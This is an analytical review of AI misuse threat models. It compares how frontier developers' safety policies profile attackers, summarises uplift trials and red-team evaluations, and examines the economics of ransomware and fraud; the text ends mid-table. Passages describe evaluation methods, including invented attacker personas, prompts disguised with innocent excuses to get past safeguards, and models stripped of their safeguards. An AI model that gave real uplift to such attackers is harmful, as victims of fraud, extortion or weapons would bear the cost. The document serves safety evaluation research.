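# AI misuse threat models and the evidence on attackers' economics and motives

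## What a misuse threat model assumes about the attacker

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to do harm, for example to break into computer networks or to plan an attack with a pathogen. The companies that build the most capable models test for it before release. They can't test against every possible attacker, so they imagine a few. Often they choose a novice, which in AI policies means a person with basic technical training but no specialist skill in the type of attack being tested. Sometimes they choose a skilled hacker or a well-funded state team. If the real attackers are different, the results of even a careful test can be useless.

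A *threat model* is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources and with what result. Its *actor profile* describes the attacker's skill, knowledge, money, time, organisation and motive. Testers mostly want to know the *uplift*, which is how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than without it. A chatbot that explains something alarming gives little uplift if the attacker could find the same explanation with a search engine in a minute.

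A developer's *frontier safety policy* is its published commitments on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if a model has them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as nested if-then commitments. The "if" is a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. A developer might restrict a model that crosses a low threshold to verified users, and might not publicly release one that crosses a high threshold. The "if" already depends on an actor profile, because a threshold such as "gives serious help to a novice" has no definite meaning until someone defines "novice".

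### Capability, intent, resources and opportunity

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, argue that the likelihood of misuse depends on the attackers' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model. It also depends on opportunity, meaning that a target is within reach when the attack can work.

A ransomware attack on a hospital (extortion by encrypting its data, stealing it, or both) requires capability, intent, resources and opportunity. A former employee who hates the hospital has savings and free time and remembers which systems are out of date, but he lacks capability because he doesn't know how to carry out an intrusion. The engineer who defends the network could attack it this afternoon but doesn't want to, so she lacks intent. A student abroad has the skill and the desire but lacks resources, with no money for servers, no partner who can move a ransom payment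 and only two free evenings a week. A practised criminal crew has the capability, intent and resources, but it lacks opportunity, at least this month, because the hospital's systems are up to date and its backups are out of reach.

A capable AI model changes these four situations to different degrees. It can teach the former employee, do some of the work that the student has no time or partner for, and help the crew look for a hospital with weaker defences. It changes the engineer's situation very little. Because people like her could attack but don't, the number of capable people is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

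Attempts to make actor profiles more precise have mostly focused on attackers' capacities. Zhang proposes to describe every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Two invented attackers illustrate the scheme, a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone and a criminal group of five seeking quick money. Their motives appear in the written descriptions but not in the scores, because the scheme has no row for motive. It also has no row for how many such people exist. Leaving these out is defensible when designing a test of capacities, but it means that a fanatic and a thief with equal skill, money and time get the same scores.

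Even a threat model that considers only attackers' capacities needs more than one figure for uplift. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone attackers mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, but their limited expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Organised groups can pool their skills to act on the same information. States probably gain less relative to what they can already do, but because they have specialist staff and advanced laboratories, even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms. The review therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

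### Expected harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, put the pieces together in a formula that risk analysts in other industries would recognise:

**expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

The number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes are separate factors because AI may both tempt more people to attack and let each of them attack faster. Intent mainly affects these first two factors, and capability mainly affects the third. Resources and opportunity can affect any of the factors.

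To see how skill affects the formula's result, suppose a new model makes attackers twice as good, meaning that each attempt is twice as likely to succeed.

| Invented threat | Actors | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare sabotage, before | 2 | 0.5 | 1% | $100 million | $1 million |
| Rare sabotage, after | 2 | 0.5 | 2% | $100 million | $2 million |
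| Common extortion, before | 5,000 | 20 | 1% | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Common extortion, after | 5,000 | 20 | 2% | $50,000 | $100 million |

Expected harm doubles in both cases, but that adds $1 million a year for the sabotage, which almost nobody attempts, and $50 million a year for the extortion. A test that measured only the change in skill would give the same result for both.

Rare attackers may still deserve developers' attention. If a successful act of sabotage did $10 billion of damage instead of $100 million, the doubling would add $100 million a year and exceed the figure for extortion. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably understates risks in which a few extreme outcomes account for much of the total, and they would model those risks separately.

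The factors also depend on one another. Murray and colleagues note that more people may try as success becomes likelier, an effect they leave out of their calculations. Suppose the better odds bring in eighteen new saboteurs, for a total of twenty. Expected harm then goes from $1 million to $20 million. So it matters a great deal why almost nobody tries. If difficulty deters people, a model that removes it could quickly increase the number of attempts, but it will not if hardly anyone wants the result. A count of past attacks alone is consistent with either explanation.

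*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the four-factor formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and found no single factor behind the rise in risk across them. This result deserves little weight because human specialists estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios. Language models playing the part of specialists supplied the other estimates, and the team calls its figures illustrative. The human estimates may be more informative. Nine security experts considered ransomware attacks on smaller firms, and they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Part of that difference arises because probabilities, unlike counts, cannot exceed one. Still, the factors on which the experts differed most include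 the ones that tests of AI models barely measure.

### Three kinds of misuse test

*Automated tasks* put questions or multi-step computer exercises to the model and score its answers without a human user. They are cheap and repeatable, and developers can run them on every new model. In a recent example from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, answered 52% of 107 questions on practical virology correctly, against 21.1% for human experts. Reflection AI adds that such a score does not directly measure laboratory success or how much the model improves a user's performance. The test does not include an attacker, so readers have to make their own assumptions about one.

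In *expert red-teaming*, specialists play the adversary and try to get dangerous help out of the model. They can adapt as they go and find things that a fixed list of questions would miss, but the results depend on who they are and what tools they have. If they succeed, they have proved that the model can give such help, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt. Goldstein and Sastry also warn of "mirroring", the habit of assuming that adversaries will misuse a system as the analyst would.

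*Human uplift trials* give some participants an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare their performance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through a set of laboratory tasks. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within chance, though the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger, so it is better evidence of the gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work than of what a novice could manage now.

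All three methods concern what happens once somebody tries. Goldstein and Sastry treat whether people do try as a separate stage, "observed use". The evidence for it comes instead from developers' monitoring of their own users, investigations by journalists and researchers, and incident databases.

### From a phrase in a policy to a safeguard

An assumption about the attacker can shape much of an evaluation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tested whether an unreleased model helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The team started by assuming that the attacker is not a subject-matter expert.

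To recruit participants, the team first had to turn that phrase into a rule. For biology, they required at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone with a degree in the field. They invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants.

The team based the task on this profile. In three of the four domains, each participant played a lone man from the "incel" (involuntary celibate) subculture who had $7,500 and aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. The team thought this ideology was a poor fit for nuclear weapons, so participants in that domain played a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000. Participants had one day to write a plan, or two days if they were in the group that first planned without the model and then revised with it.

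Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The model counted as giving material uplift only if it raised some score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with its help. It met that standard only in the radiological domain. After this result, new training data was aimed at the weak spots, the content filter was updated, and the test was repeated. The modified model no longer met the standard for material uplift.

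For a threat model that instead starts with a radicalised graduate researcher, Zhang suggests recruiting people with doctoral-level expertise and testing them on long planning tasks rather than factual questions. Such a trial might find more uplift or less, but it would measure uplift in different people and on different tasks, and a developer who acted on the results might well choose a different safeguard.

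The assumed attacker also varies among studies that use the word "novice". Half the participants in Hong and colleagues' study came from biological subjects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used ten people from fields such as English and philosophy for its written questions and 47 people with a technical background and programming experience for its coding tasks, and counted all of them as biology novices. Zhang reports that participants with AI in that study were about four times as accurate as those without. This does not contradict the near-zero result from the laboratory, because the people, the tasks and the definition of success were all different. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift "not well defined" in general and recommends defining it each time from an explicit model of the risk.

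Gupta and colleagues did not test the motive in the attacker profile, which participants took from a one-page biography. A developer can use the study to estimate how well such a man might plan, but not how many such men there are. The team used the historical record only to set a benchmark for how often real attempts succeed, which is evidence about the third factor in the formula, the chance of success, and not about the first two.

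### Four ways to be wrong about an attacker

Do the attackers described in AI developers' threat models match the evidence on who attacks, why, with what means and how often? Where they do not, does the mismatch cause *misallocation*, meaning that dividing the same safety effort differently would prevent more harm?

Security analysts have been wrong before about who would misuse a technology, why, and how. Goldstein and Sastry recount that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared the Soviet Union would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. The threat that emerged was criminals who used encryption to hide from the police.

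Those errors occurred together, but each can occur alone. A developer may expect a lone beginner when the attackers are experienced teams. It may identify the attacker correctly but mistake the motive, and so misjudge who is at risk, since someone who wants money will pass over a victim who cannot pay, while someone who wants destruction will not care. It may also get the person and motive right but miss the means. Goldstein and Sastry imagine terrorists who use a language model to plan the timing and logistics of an attack when the testers had been checking for weapon recipes. Finally, a developer may describe the attacker accurately but misjudge how often such a person appears, which could be only once in twenty years.

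A developer may deliberately test against a stronger attacker than any on record, to leave a margin for what the tests miss, so a mismatch is not always a mistake. When it is a mistake, the fix depends on which assumption is wrong. If testers are wrong about who attacks, they need different participants. If they are wrong about motive, they need different targets and a different idea of what the attacker counts as success. If they are wrong about means, they need different tasks. If they are wrong about frequency, the test can stay the same, but its share of the safety budget should change.

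## The attacker profiles in AI developers' policies and tests

In April 2026 Zhang searched the frontier safety policies of twelve AI developers for every phrase that describes an attacker. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe none. At least eight of the others describe one for chemical and biological weapons, mostly in a few words, and fewer do so for cyberattacks. The table shortens their wording as it stood on 21 April 2026. Only Anthropic's row is newer, and follows the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July.

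| Developer | Attacker in chemical and biological threats | Attacker in cyber threats |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | someone who is not a subject-matter expert | someone moderately skilled, for example with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations |
| Anthropic | people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate technical degree; for novel weapons, a well-resourced team | none |
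| G42 | someone with only introductory biology experience | "a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | actors with low to medium resources | well-resourced state actors |
| Magic | a malicious non-expert or expert | a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | from small cells of low or moderate skill to a group with extensive resources | no attacker, only a task that takes expert teams a month or more |
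| Microsoft | from people with a technical education to PhD-level experts | from low-skilled actors to a well-resourced expert |
| OpenAI | "novices" with a basic relevant technical background; experts | "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers" |

Several of these attackers have roughly an undergraduate's education, but they know different things. Amazon's cyber attacker understands hacking, Anthropic's attacker may have a degree in any technical subject, and G42's knows only a little biology. Someone with a bachelor's degree in biology fits Anthropic's profile, but Gupta and colleagues, some of them from Amazon, excluded such people from their biology test. Two companies could therefore both report that a model gives beginners little help, but mean different people by "beginners".

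Vague labels also leave testers to settle practical questions. Zhang's example is how many tries a model gets at a task, which the phrase "low-skilled actor" doesn't specify. A tester who allows a hundred tries and counts a single success is assuming an attacker with time and money for computing, while a tester who allows five is assuming one with less time or less money.

Magic's profile is the most exact, specifying a skill level, a deadline and a budget. Someone with $1 million could hire experienced hackers, so it isn't obvious why this attacker would be limited to an undergraduate's skills. The budget makes more sense as a limit on how hard testers should push the model than as a description of a particular attacker.

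Google DeepMind may mention "well-resourced state actors" as potential thieves of the model rather than as users, because the phrase comes from a page that also considers who could steal it. Google's cyber threshold doesn't describe an attacker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares it with OpenAI's. Google's threshold applies when a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold applies when a model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google's, because a capability leads to expected harm only if enough people use it. Google therefore needs to estimate how many attackers there are.

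OpenAI also has a "Critical" level. One way for a model to reach it is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The attacker's education then hardly matters, because the model supplies the skill and the attacker needs only access to it and a reason to use it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

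Anthropic has changed its profile of the more capable weapons-maker at least twice. In March 2025 its policy covered help to "moderately resourced state programs". The version that Zhang read instead described moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May 2026 to match its threat model more closely, and by July the attacker was a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. The worry is that a model could replace a kind of specialist that perhaps only a few hundred people in the world are. Anthropic adds that it has in mind teams that would be realistic for real attackers, but the policy doesn't include an estimate of how many such teams exist.

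The same policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues recount that an earlier version mentioned sophisticated destructive attacks but left the threshold for later, and that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anthropic does consider the risk, and it kept its Mythos model from general release because of cyber concerns. But without a stated threshold, outsiders can't check a decision like that against any particular attacker.

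Zhang's survey leaves out most of the companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download, because developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have said little in public about attackers. This gap matters because these companies can't withdraw a model or monitor its use after release. Some Chinese developers have said more. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes "threat source" as one of three dimensions of its risk analysis, alongside the deployment environment and the model's capability.

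### How much harm counts

Policies also select attackers indirectly, by setting a minimum level of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a companion document on legal requirements, still calls the older framework the foundation of the company's approach. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is an event with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set much lower thresholds, defining a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage.

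Ordinary cybercrime does far less damage per incident. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime with reported losses of $16.6 billion, according to Anterola and colleagues. That is about $19,300 per complaint, so more than 50,000 average complaints would be needed to reach $1 billion. But they use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion that includes spending on defence. Cybercrime may therefore cost the world as much in a year as a single catastrophe by OpenAI's definition, without any one crime coming near $1 billion.

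Whether a policy covers those criminals depends on whether the developer adds small harms together. SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, which excludes nearly all fraud. OpenAI's "High" threshold could include many small attacks because it refers to scaling, and Google's could too because it uses expected harm, which is a sum. Anthropic deliberately restricts its scaling policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other misuse to its usage policy. If a frontier safety policy omits fraudsters, that is therefore weak evidence that the company has no safeguards against fraud, but it does mean that fraud won't trigger that policy's strongest commitments.

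### Six attributes and five tiers

Zhang divides each of the six attributes into four or five tiers, which are meant to replace labels like "low-skilled".

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | types prompts into existing products | extends what anyone thought possible with a model |
| Prior knowledge of the field | none that is relevant | intuitive mastery and original work |
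| Organisation | one person, or a few who share every job | an institution of 100 or more that keeps its knowledge when people leave |
| Infrastructure | whatever the public can get | large permanent facilities |
| Money | under $1,000 | over $10 million |
| Time | under a day | over six months |

The money tiers draw on what attackers have actually spent. In a sample of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme. Magic's $1 million attacker and Anthropic's team with millions both have far more money than the typical plotter in the European sample. This suggests that attackers with that much money are uncommon, but it doesn't prove the profiles wrong, because few of those plotters were attempting anything as ambitious as a novel pathogen.

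The evidence on time is rougher. Of 1,360 American terrorism cases, 272 had usable dates, and planning took ten days or less in about a fifth of those. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the time intruders spend in a network before being detected, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that the first figure measures preparation while the second measures the attack itself, and treats both as rough guides to where the tiers should begin and end.

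An older scale comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In a 2024 report on preventing the theft of AI models, its researchers sorted attackers into five levels of "operational capacity":

1. amateurs;
2. professionals who attack opportunistically, such as one skilled person with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment;
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions;
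5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

RAND's scale is easier to use because one number covers skill, headcount, equipment, money and time. It works less well for attackers whose strengths are uneven. Magic's undergraduate has a hundred times the budget of RAND's level-two professional but less skill, which makes the undergraduate hard to place on RAND's scale, whereas Zhang's six scores can describe that combination.

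RAND's scale slightly reflects motive, while Zhang's does not. Levels four and five differ partly in how much the institution wants the target. The same intelligence agency, with the same staff, could run a level-four operation against one company and a level-five operation against another.

Zhang does not explain why motive has no score. The omission seems to follow from the scheme's starting definition, which covers only capacities that help adversaries cause harm with AI. There are decent reasons for this limit. Testers can recruit volunteers with a given level of biology knowledge, but not volunteers who want to kill people. And a company that releases a model's weights cannot turn away users with bad aims, so it may prefer to assume that users with every motive will eventually appear. That assumption is reasonable for judging whether somebody will try, but much less useful for estimating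 how many people will.

### Two attackers with the same scores

Zhang's criminal group of five has an informal leader, rented infrastructure, commercially available tools and between $50,000 and $1 million. They know AI well, know less about their targets, and have up to a week. A second group could have the same six scores and want to destroy a particular company because its members hate what the company does.

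Both groups may want the same help with breaking in, but their needs differ after that. The criminals have to leave the victim able to recover, because recovery is what they are selling. They also need to judge what the company can afford, negotiate, and receive money without exposing themselves. A model that reads financial accounts quickly and writes persuasive letters in good German could be more useful to them than one that finds software flaws. The saboteurs need none of this and would prefer that the company never recovered.

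The criminals and the saboteurs would also react differently to a safeguard. If the model refuses to help against one well-defended firm, the criminals can try a weaker firm, a model with weaker safeguards or another kind of fraud, whichever pays best. The saboteurs have only one target, so they might give up, or they might continue long after the attempt had stopped making financial sense. If they succeed, they may stop, whereas the criminals will probably attack again soon.

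So a test that counts the company's computers a group can disable would give both groups the same result and miss most of the model's benefit to the criminals.

The thought experiment exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the scores partly reflect motive. Zhang explains the criminals' short time horizon by their wish for a quick payoff. Changing the group's aim would probably mean changing its time score too, and perhaps its budget, since people who expect a return can justify spending more. Real attackers with different aims and identical scores may be fairly rare. Still, a reader who sees only "up to a week" can't tell whether the group is greedy, impatient or afraid of arrest, and those call for different responses.

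### Threat models that count costs and attempts

Several research teams have built threat models that give more weight to economics than the policies do. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), argues that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attacking. Some stages of an attack have always been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill, so complex attacks have been limited to well-resourced groups. If AI makes those stages cheap, more people can attack, and existing attackers can attack more often.

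The team proposes to measure this by tracking the cost of a fixed set of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the cost of a fixed basket of goods. To choose the set, they analysed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and picked seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown software flaws. They then identified bottlenecks in each type, using investigators' timelines of real breaches and experts' estimates of relative cost. Finally, they tested an AI model on tasks that resembled those bottlenecks.

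An example with invented numbers shows why bottlenecks matter. Suppose an attacker spends $2,000 finding a target, $30,000 breaking in and $8,000 collecting the money, and the attack brings in $35,000 on average.

| | Without AI | AI halves the cost of finding a target | AI halves the cost of breaking in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist's total cost | $40,000 | $39,000 | $25,000 |
| Extortionist's average profit | −$5,000 | −$4,000 | $10,000 |
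| Saboteur's total cost (no money to collect) | $32,000 | $31,000 | $17,000 |

Help with finding targets changes almost nothing, while equally good help with breaking in makes an unprofitable business profitable. The saboteur makes no profit in any column, but he is limited by his budget. With $20,000 in savings, he can afford the attack only in the last column. The same fall in cost therefore brings in criminals once the attack is profitable and saboteurs once they can afford it, so an analyst needs to know the motive to predict either.

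Rodriguez and colleagues' framework covers the time and skill an attack requires, its success rate and the number of targets an attacker can handle, but not income from ransom or resale. The results they report are also mostly success rates, so it still takes judgement to infer from a model's success at a task that an attack has become cheaper. One of their main sources was the use of Google's Gemini by known hacking groups that are persistent, well organised and often backed by governments. A selection of attacks based on such groups may represent the work of spies better than that of ordinary thieves.

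The test results are now mainly of historical interest. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including only one of the twelve hardest. Its success rate was 40% on tasks about avoiding detection and 6.25% on exploiting software flaws. The paper concluded that AI mostly gave attackers speed and scale rather than breakthrough abilities. OpenAI's statement about Astra, about seventeen months later, shows how quickly such a conclusion can become outdated. The paper's finding that testers had concentrated on software flaws and neglected stages such as reconnaissance and staying hidden is more durable.

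The nine cyber risk models by Murray and colleagues, from a team led by SaferAI, go further towards counting attackers. They describe attackers partly on RAND's scale. For example, a level-three group carries out ransomware attacks, and a level-four institution disrupts infrastructure. The team first used intelligence reports and past cases to estimate each threat without AI, and divided the attack into steps. The next task was to estimate how the four factors in the expected-harm formula would change if an AI model could solve problems of a given difficulty on two public cybersecurity benchmarks. A computer simulation then combined the estimates into a range for yearly economic damage.

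In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk. A system that could reliably solve every benchmark task raised it considerably more. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Many of the policies begin with a novice, but if this finding is right, a developer can't assume that the threat from the least skilled attackers grows most.

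The conclusion may be wrong because so many of the estimates came from language models. In the one case where human experts also made estimates, the language models predicted less total risk than the experts did, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks became harder. This suggests that the language models' estimates are least reliable for strong AI systems, where they matter most.

Even these models leave out the attacker's own profit and loss. They measure damage by what victims lose, which can be far more than what criminals earn, and the number of attackers is an estimated input, not derived from whether the attack is profitable. The closest they come to a profit motive is what the team calls "target uplift", an attacker's increased ability to go after larger, more valuable and better-defended victims.

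Anterola and colleagues adapt the same approach to ask when a developer should tighten its safeguards, adding a factor for how people get access to the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public service and lower for access limited to approved users. It can be higher than 1 for downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. They present their cyber figures as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biology too limited to set any numerical threshold.

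### A test built around fraud

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute chose scenarios involving romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives, partly because these crimes are already common. Romance fraud costs people in the UK £106 million a year, and identity fraud makes up 59% of reported fraud cases. The attackers in these scenarios want money, and law enforcement experts who knew how such people operate checked the scenarios.

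The team wrote three versions of each crime, one for a lone criminal with little technical skill, one for a lone criminal with technical knowledge, and one for an organised group. Each version had twelve prompts that followed the crime from planning to expansion. The team wrote each set of prompts twice, once stating the criminal purpose openly and once giving an innocent excuse, such as research for a security talk. They ran these conversations on fourteen models, for 20,088 evaluations in total, and another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 6.

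Most answers were of little use to a criminal. When answers were scored on how ready they were to use, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning a criminal could use the material immediately. For two "uncensored" models, which other developers had altered to remove their safeguards, 22.5% of answers scored 4 or more. Including an innocent excuse in the request raised the average score by 0.86 points.

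The AI models answered a beginner and an organised group in much the same way. On the scale of the team's statistical model, the gap between the most and least helpful AI models was 4.82, compared with 2.86 between honest and disguised requests and only 0.35 between types of attacker. The experiment can't show whether attacker profiles matter for fraud itself, because no criminals or volunteers took part and the attacker existed only in the wording of prompts that the team fixed in advance. An organised group might still do far more than a beginner with the same answer, because it has people to make the calls and accounts to receive the money.

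The AI Security Institute's short summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes the most useful answers almost entirely to models with weakened or missing safeguards. That seems too strong, because the highest predicted score for gathering information in the full results belonged to Mistral Medium, which was not one of the two uncensored models.

Mai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They had no comparison group using a search engine and relied on experts' judgment of what a search would find, so the scores measure how helpful the answers were and only approximate uplift. Their attempts to get round safeguards were simple, and the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. They also tested only text, although much of the reported fraud that uses AI involves fake images and video.

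## Profit: how ransomware and other cybercrime earn money

Ransomware has the best-documented finances of any cybercrime because victims pay in cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record, and several gangs' internal messages have leaked. The typical attacker in these records looks like a small business with staff, suppliers and running costs, which is hard to guess from a label like "low-skilled actor".

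### Who does the work and what they earn

A ransomware attack often starts with an *initial access broker*, who breaks into networks and sells access to them. The buyer is usually an *affiliate*, who carries out the rest of the intrusion with a ransomware group's tools in return for a share of the ransom. The group's developers write and maintain those tools. A negotiator bargains with the victim, and a money launderer converts the cryptocurrency into spendable money. One person may do several of these jobs.

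The broker charges a fixed price and earns nothing extra if the victim later pays millions. The average price was $439 in early 2026, down from about $1,427 three years earlier. Chainalysis, a blockchain-tracing company, published these figures from the cybercrime prevention firm Darkweb IQ in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). Access that includes control of a large company's whole network still costs much more.

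Affiliates earn a commission. LockBit, for years one of the most active groups, let them keep 80% of each ransom, according to US prosecutors. Affiliates collected the money themselves and then passed on the group's 20%, so they didn't have to trust the group to pay them. They also did much of the negotiating themselves, according to thousands of messages in a database from LockBit's affiliate website that leaked in May 2025.

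Conti was more like an ordinary employer. *Money Over Morals* (2023) combined over 168,000 of its leaked messages with its cryptocurrency transactions to estimate its revenue, operating costs and the salary for each role. Check Point, a security company that read the same leak, found that coders drew a regular salary while negotiators earned between 0.5% and 1% of each ransom. Conti divided its income in regular proportions, and *Money Over Morals* searched the blockchain for that pattern and found another $83.9 million in likely ransom payments.

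The table divides an imaginary ransom of $400,000 using these rates. No real group combined them in this way.

| Role | How the person earns | Income from a $400,000 ransom |
|---|---|---|
| Access broker | fixed price, at the 2026 average | $439 |
| Affiliate | 80%, as at LockBit, less the cost of access and helpers | up to $320,000 |
| Group leader and developers | 20%, as at LockBit | $80,000 |
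| Negotiator | 0.5% to 1%, as at Conti | $2,000 to $4,000 |
| Money launderer | usually a percentage of the sum laundered | varies |

The broker gets about 0.1%, so an affiliate with a few hundred dollars can buy access instead of breaking in. The low price doesn't mean that breaking in is easy, since brokers also compete with one another and Darkweb IQ describes an oversupply of cheap access.

The newest leak, from October 2026, comes from the Silent Ransom Group, also called Luna Moth, which steals data and threatens to publish it without encrypting anything. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that the gang tracked its victims like sales leads, through stages called "chat", "offer", "contract" and "gold". In one negotiation, an opening offer of $100,000 drew mockery, and the records end with a $6 million contract. The gang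 also used disguised job advertisements to hire people to enter victims' offices. Its apparent leader estimated that only one recruit in ten was usable. Some took the money and vanished, and others backed out at the office entrance.

*Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (Palmer, 2026) reports that even the gang's telephone calls needed two people, one to keep the victim calm and one to work on the victim's computer, and that the callers had scripts for people who became suspicious. Some of the leaked archive is boasting and fantasy, but Chainalysis has tied cryptocurrency addresses in it to known extortions by the group, and the FBI has separately warned about the office visits. The gang's main difficulty was finding reliable staff, so an AI model that excelled at finding software flaws would have done little for it.

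Other records also show how much of the work is commercial. Members of Black Basta, whose chats leaked in February 2025, used a commercial database of company information to research their targets. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), Ben Collier and colleagues at Cambridge compared the people who keep criminal servers running to junior IT support staff, who tend to get bored and leave. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) calls the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and managing customers a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. The paper covers the ordinary cybercrime underground, not serious organised crime, so the point may apply less to the richest gangs.

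The sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus, drawing on more than 200 interviews, also described an industry with specialised jobs in *Industry of Anonymity* (2018). A recurring problem for the criminals is that they need partners but cannot go to court when a partner cheats them. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) identify this lack of trust as one of the obstacles to criminals adopting new technology.

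Lusthaus also helped to build the World Cybercrime Index (2024), for which 92 experts named the countries where the most significant cybercriminals are based. Russia came first, followed by Ukraine, China, the United States, Nigeria and Romania. The index records experts' opinions and doesn't count offenders, and the experts may notice some kinds of criminal more than others. Still, vulnerable computers are everywhere, so the concentration of cybercriminals in certain countries suggests that they also need things that are less evenly spread, such as partners, teachers and tolerant governments.

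### What victims pay

Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransomware payments worldwide in 2025, 8% less than its current figure for 2024. It identifies cryptocurrency addresses that belong to criminals and adds up what they receive, so its totals grow as it identifies more addresses. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, which it later raised to $892 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The first estimate for 2025 is slightly higher than the first estimate for 2024, so it is safer to describe payments as flat than as falling.

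*Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from the US Treasury's FinCEN, adds up the ransomware payments in suspicious transaction reports from banks and other financial companies. The total fell from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, after police action against two of the largest groups, ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit. These totals may be too low, because they omit payments that financial companies didn't notice or report, or too high, because some reports cover payments that were only attempted or include other transactions by the same people.

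Both organisations can count payments, but they can't easily count the victims who refused to pay. Companies that help victims have better evidence on refusals. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists, publishes figures from its own cases every quarter, most recently in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). GuidePoint, another security firm, does the same, and Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that GuidePoint's latest figures cover 29 cases, of which about six ended in payment. The security company Sophos surveys organisations instead, and its *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives a far higher payment rate.

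| Basis of the figures | Share of victims who paid | Typical payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payments traced on blockchains, 2025 | 28% | median of nearly $60,000 |
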